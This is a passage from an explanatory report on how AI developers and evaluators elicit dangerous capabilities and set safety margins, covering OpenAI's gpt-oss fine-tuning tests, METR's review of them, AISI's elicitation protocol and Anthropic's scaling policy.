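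Choosing a test much easier than the dangerous task also gives a margin. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* quotes a developer's argument that models unable to solve certain hacking challenges are unlikely to help experts with real attacks. With such a test, it matters less if elicitation falls moderately short, because a model that could barely pass would still be far from able to do the dangerous task.

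### What developers and evaluators do

OpenAI's general policy is to treat the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. Its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, says this in a passage quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, calls such results "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling". A lower bound can show that a model has crossed a threshold but not that it hasn't, so OpenAI also needs a margin to clear a model for release. OpenAI says that it incorporates "appropriate safety margins" but doesn't say how large they are. It has also treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out.

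OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the fine-tuned model's biology tests as designed to show "upper-bound capabilities". It describes the hacking results as likely lower bounds, because better elicitation or scaffolding (the software and tools around the model) could raise them substantially. Both sets of results come from the same general reinforcement learning method. The table draws on the model card and the paper by Wallace and colleagues to compare that work with the conditions above.

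| Condition | What OpenAI reported for gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Signal that rewards the ability | Training on biology questions and 264 hacking challenges, but no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws |
| Sweep of rates and seeds | Settings checked with in-house researchers; no comparison of rates or seeds |
| Several prompt formats | No comparison |
| Flattened curve | Biology scores plotted during training; no curve for more data |
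| Recovery of a planted ability | None |
| Safety margin | Comparison with o3; no numerical margin |

For hacking, Wallace and colleagues used a separate set of challenges to decide when to stop training and kept the professional-level ones for the final test, which is a sound way to choose a checkpoint. Training raised the professional score only slightly, within the margin of error. They also tried supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful attempts, and had the model choose the best of several next actions at each step. None of the additional methods gained more than four points. Agreement among several methods is better evidence of a limit than one run, though all the methods might miss the same prompt.

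The remaining failures give some reason to suspect that better prompts exist. The model misunderstood time limits, made poor use of hints and gave up on promising approaches too early. A page of advice might well help with such mistakes, as GEPA's prompts did on other tasks. But gpt-oss had already been trained extensively to work as an agent, and Wallace and colleagues think this is why further training helped so little. They acknowledge that their small training sets and simple scaffolding may have led them to underestimate the model. More pretraining on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out might also have raised the scores.

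METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations, limited to changes OpenAI could make within 14 business days. By METR's count, OpenAI carried out eight, including five of the six most urgent. One result was more training data on finding errors in laboratory protocols. That skill was important because OpenAI considered o3 close to its high-risk threshold, and finding protocol errors was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline.

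METR's sixth urgent recommendation was that OpenAI publish clear criteria for calling a model high-risk. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them or explain how it chose them. Without the thresholds, outsiders can't tell how much better a prompt would have to be to change the decision. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published review, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

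Other evaluators rely more on prompts and tools. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists better prompts, external tools, choosing among several answers, scaffolding and teams of models, but not fine-tuning. AISI cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have. That range could help set a margin for a model whose evaluators haven't tried these techniques. In its checklist, AISI also asks researchers to report failed experiments, which would provide some of the past cases needed to set a margin.

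The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model under its existing safeguards if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, which is also a margin test. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026. By then, its main difficulty in measuring how well models could automate research was that the tests were too easy. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Better fine-tuning wouldn't have solved this problem, because when a model already scores near the maximum, the test can't measure how much a better prompt would add.
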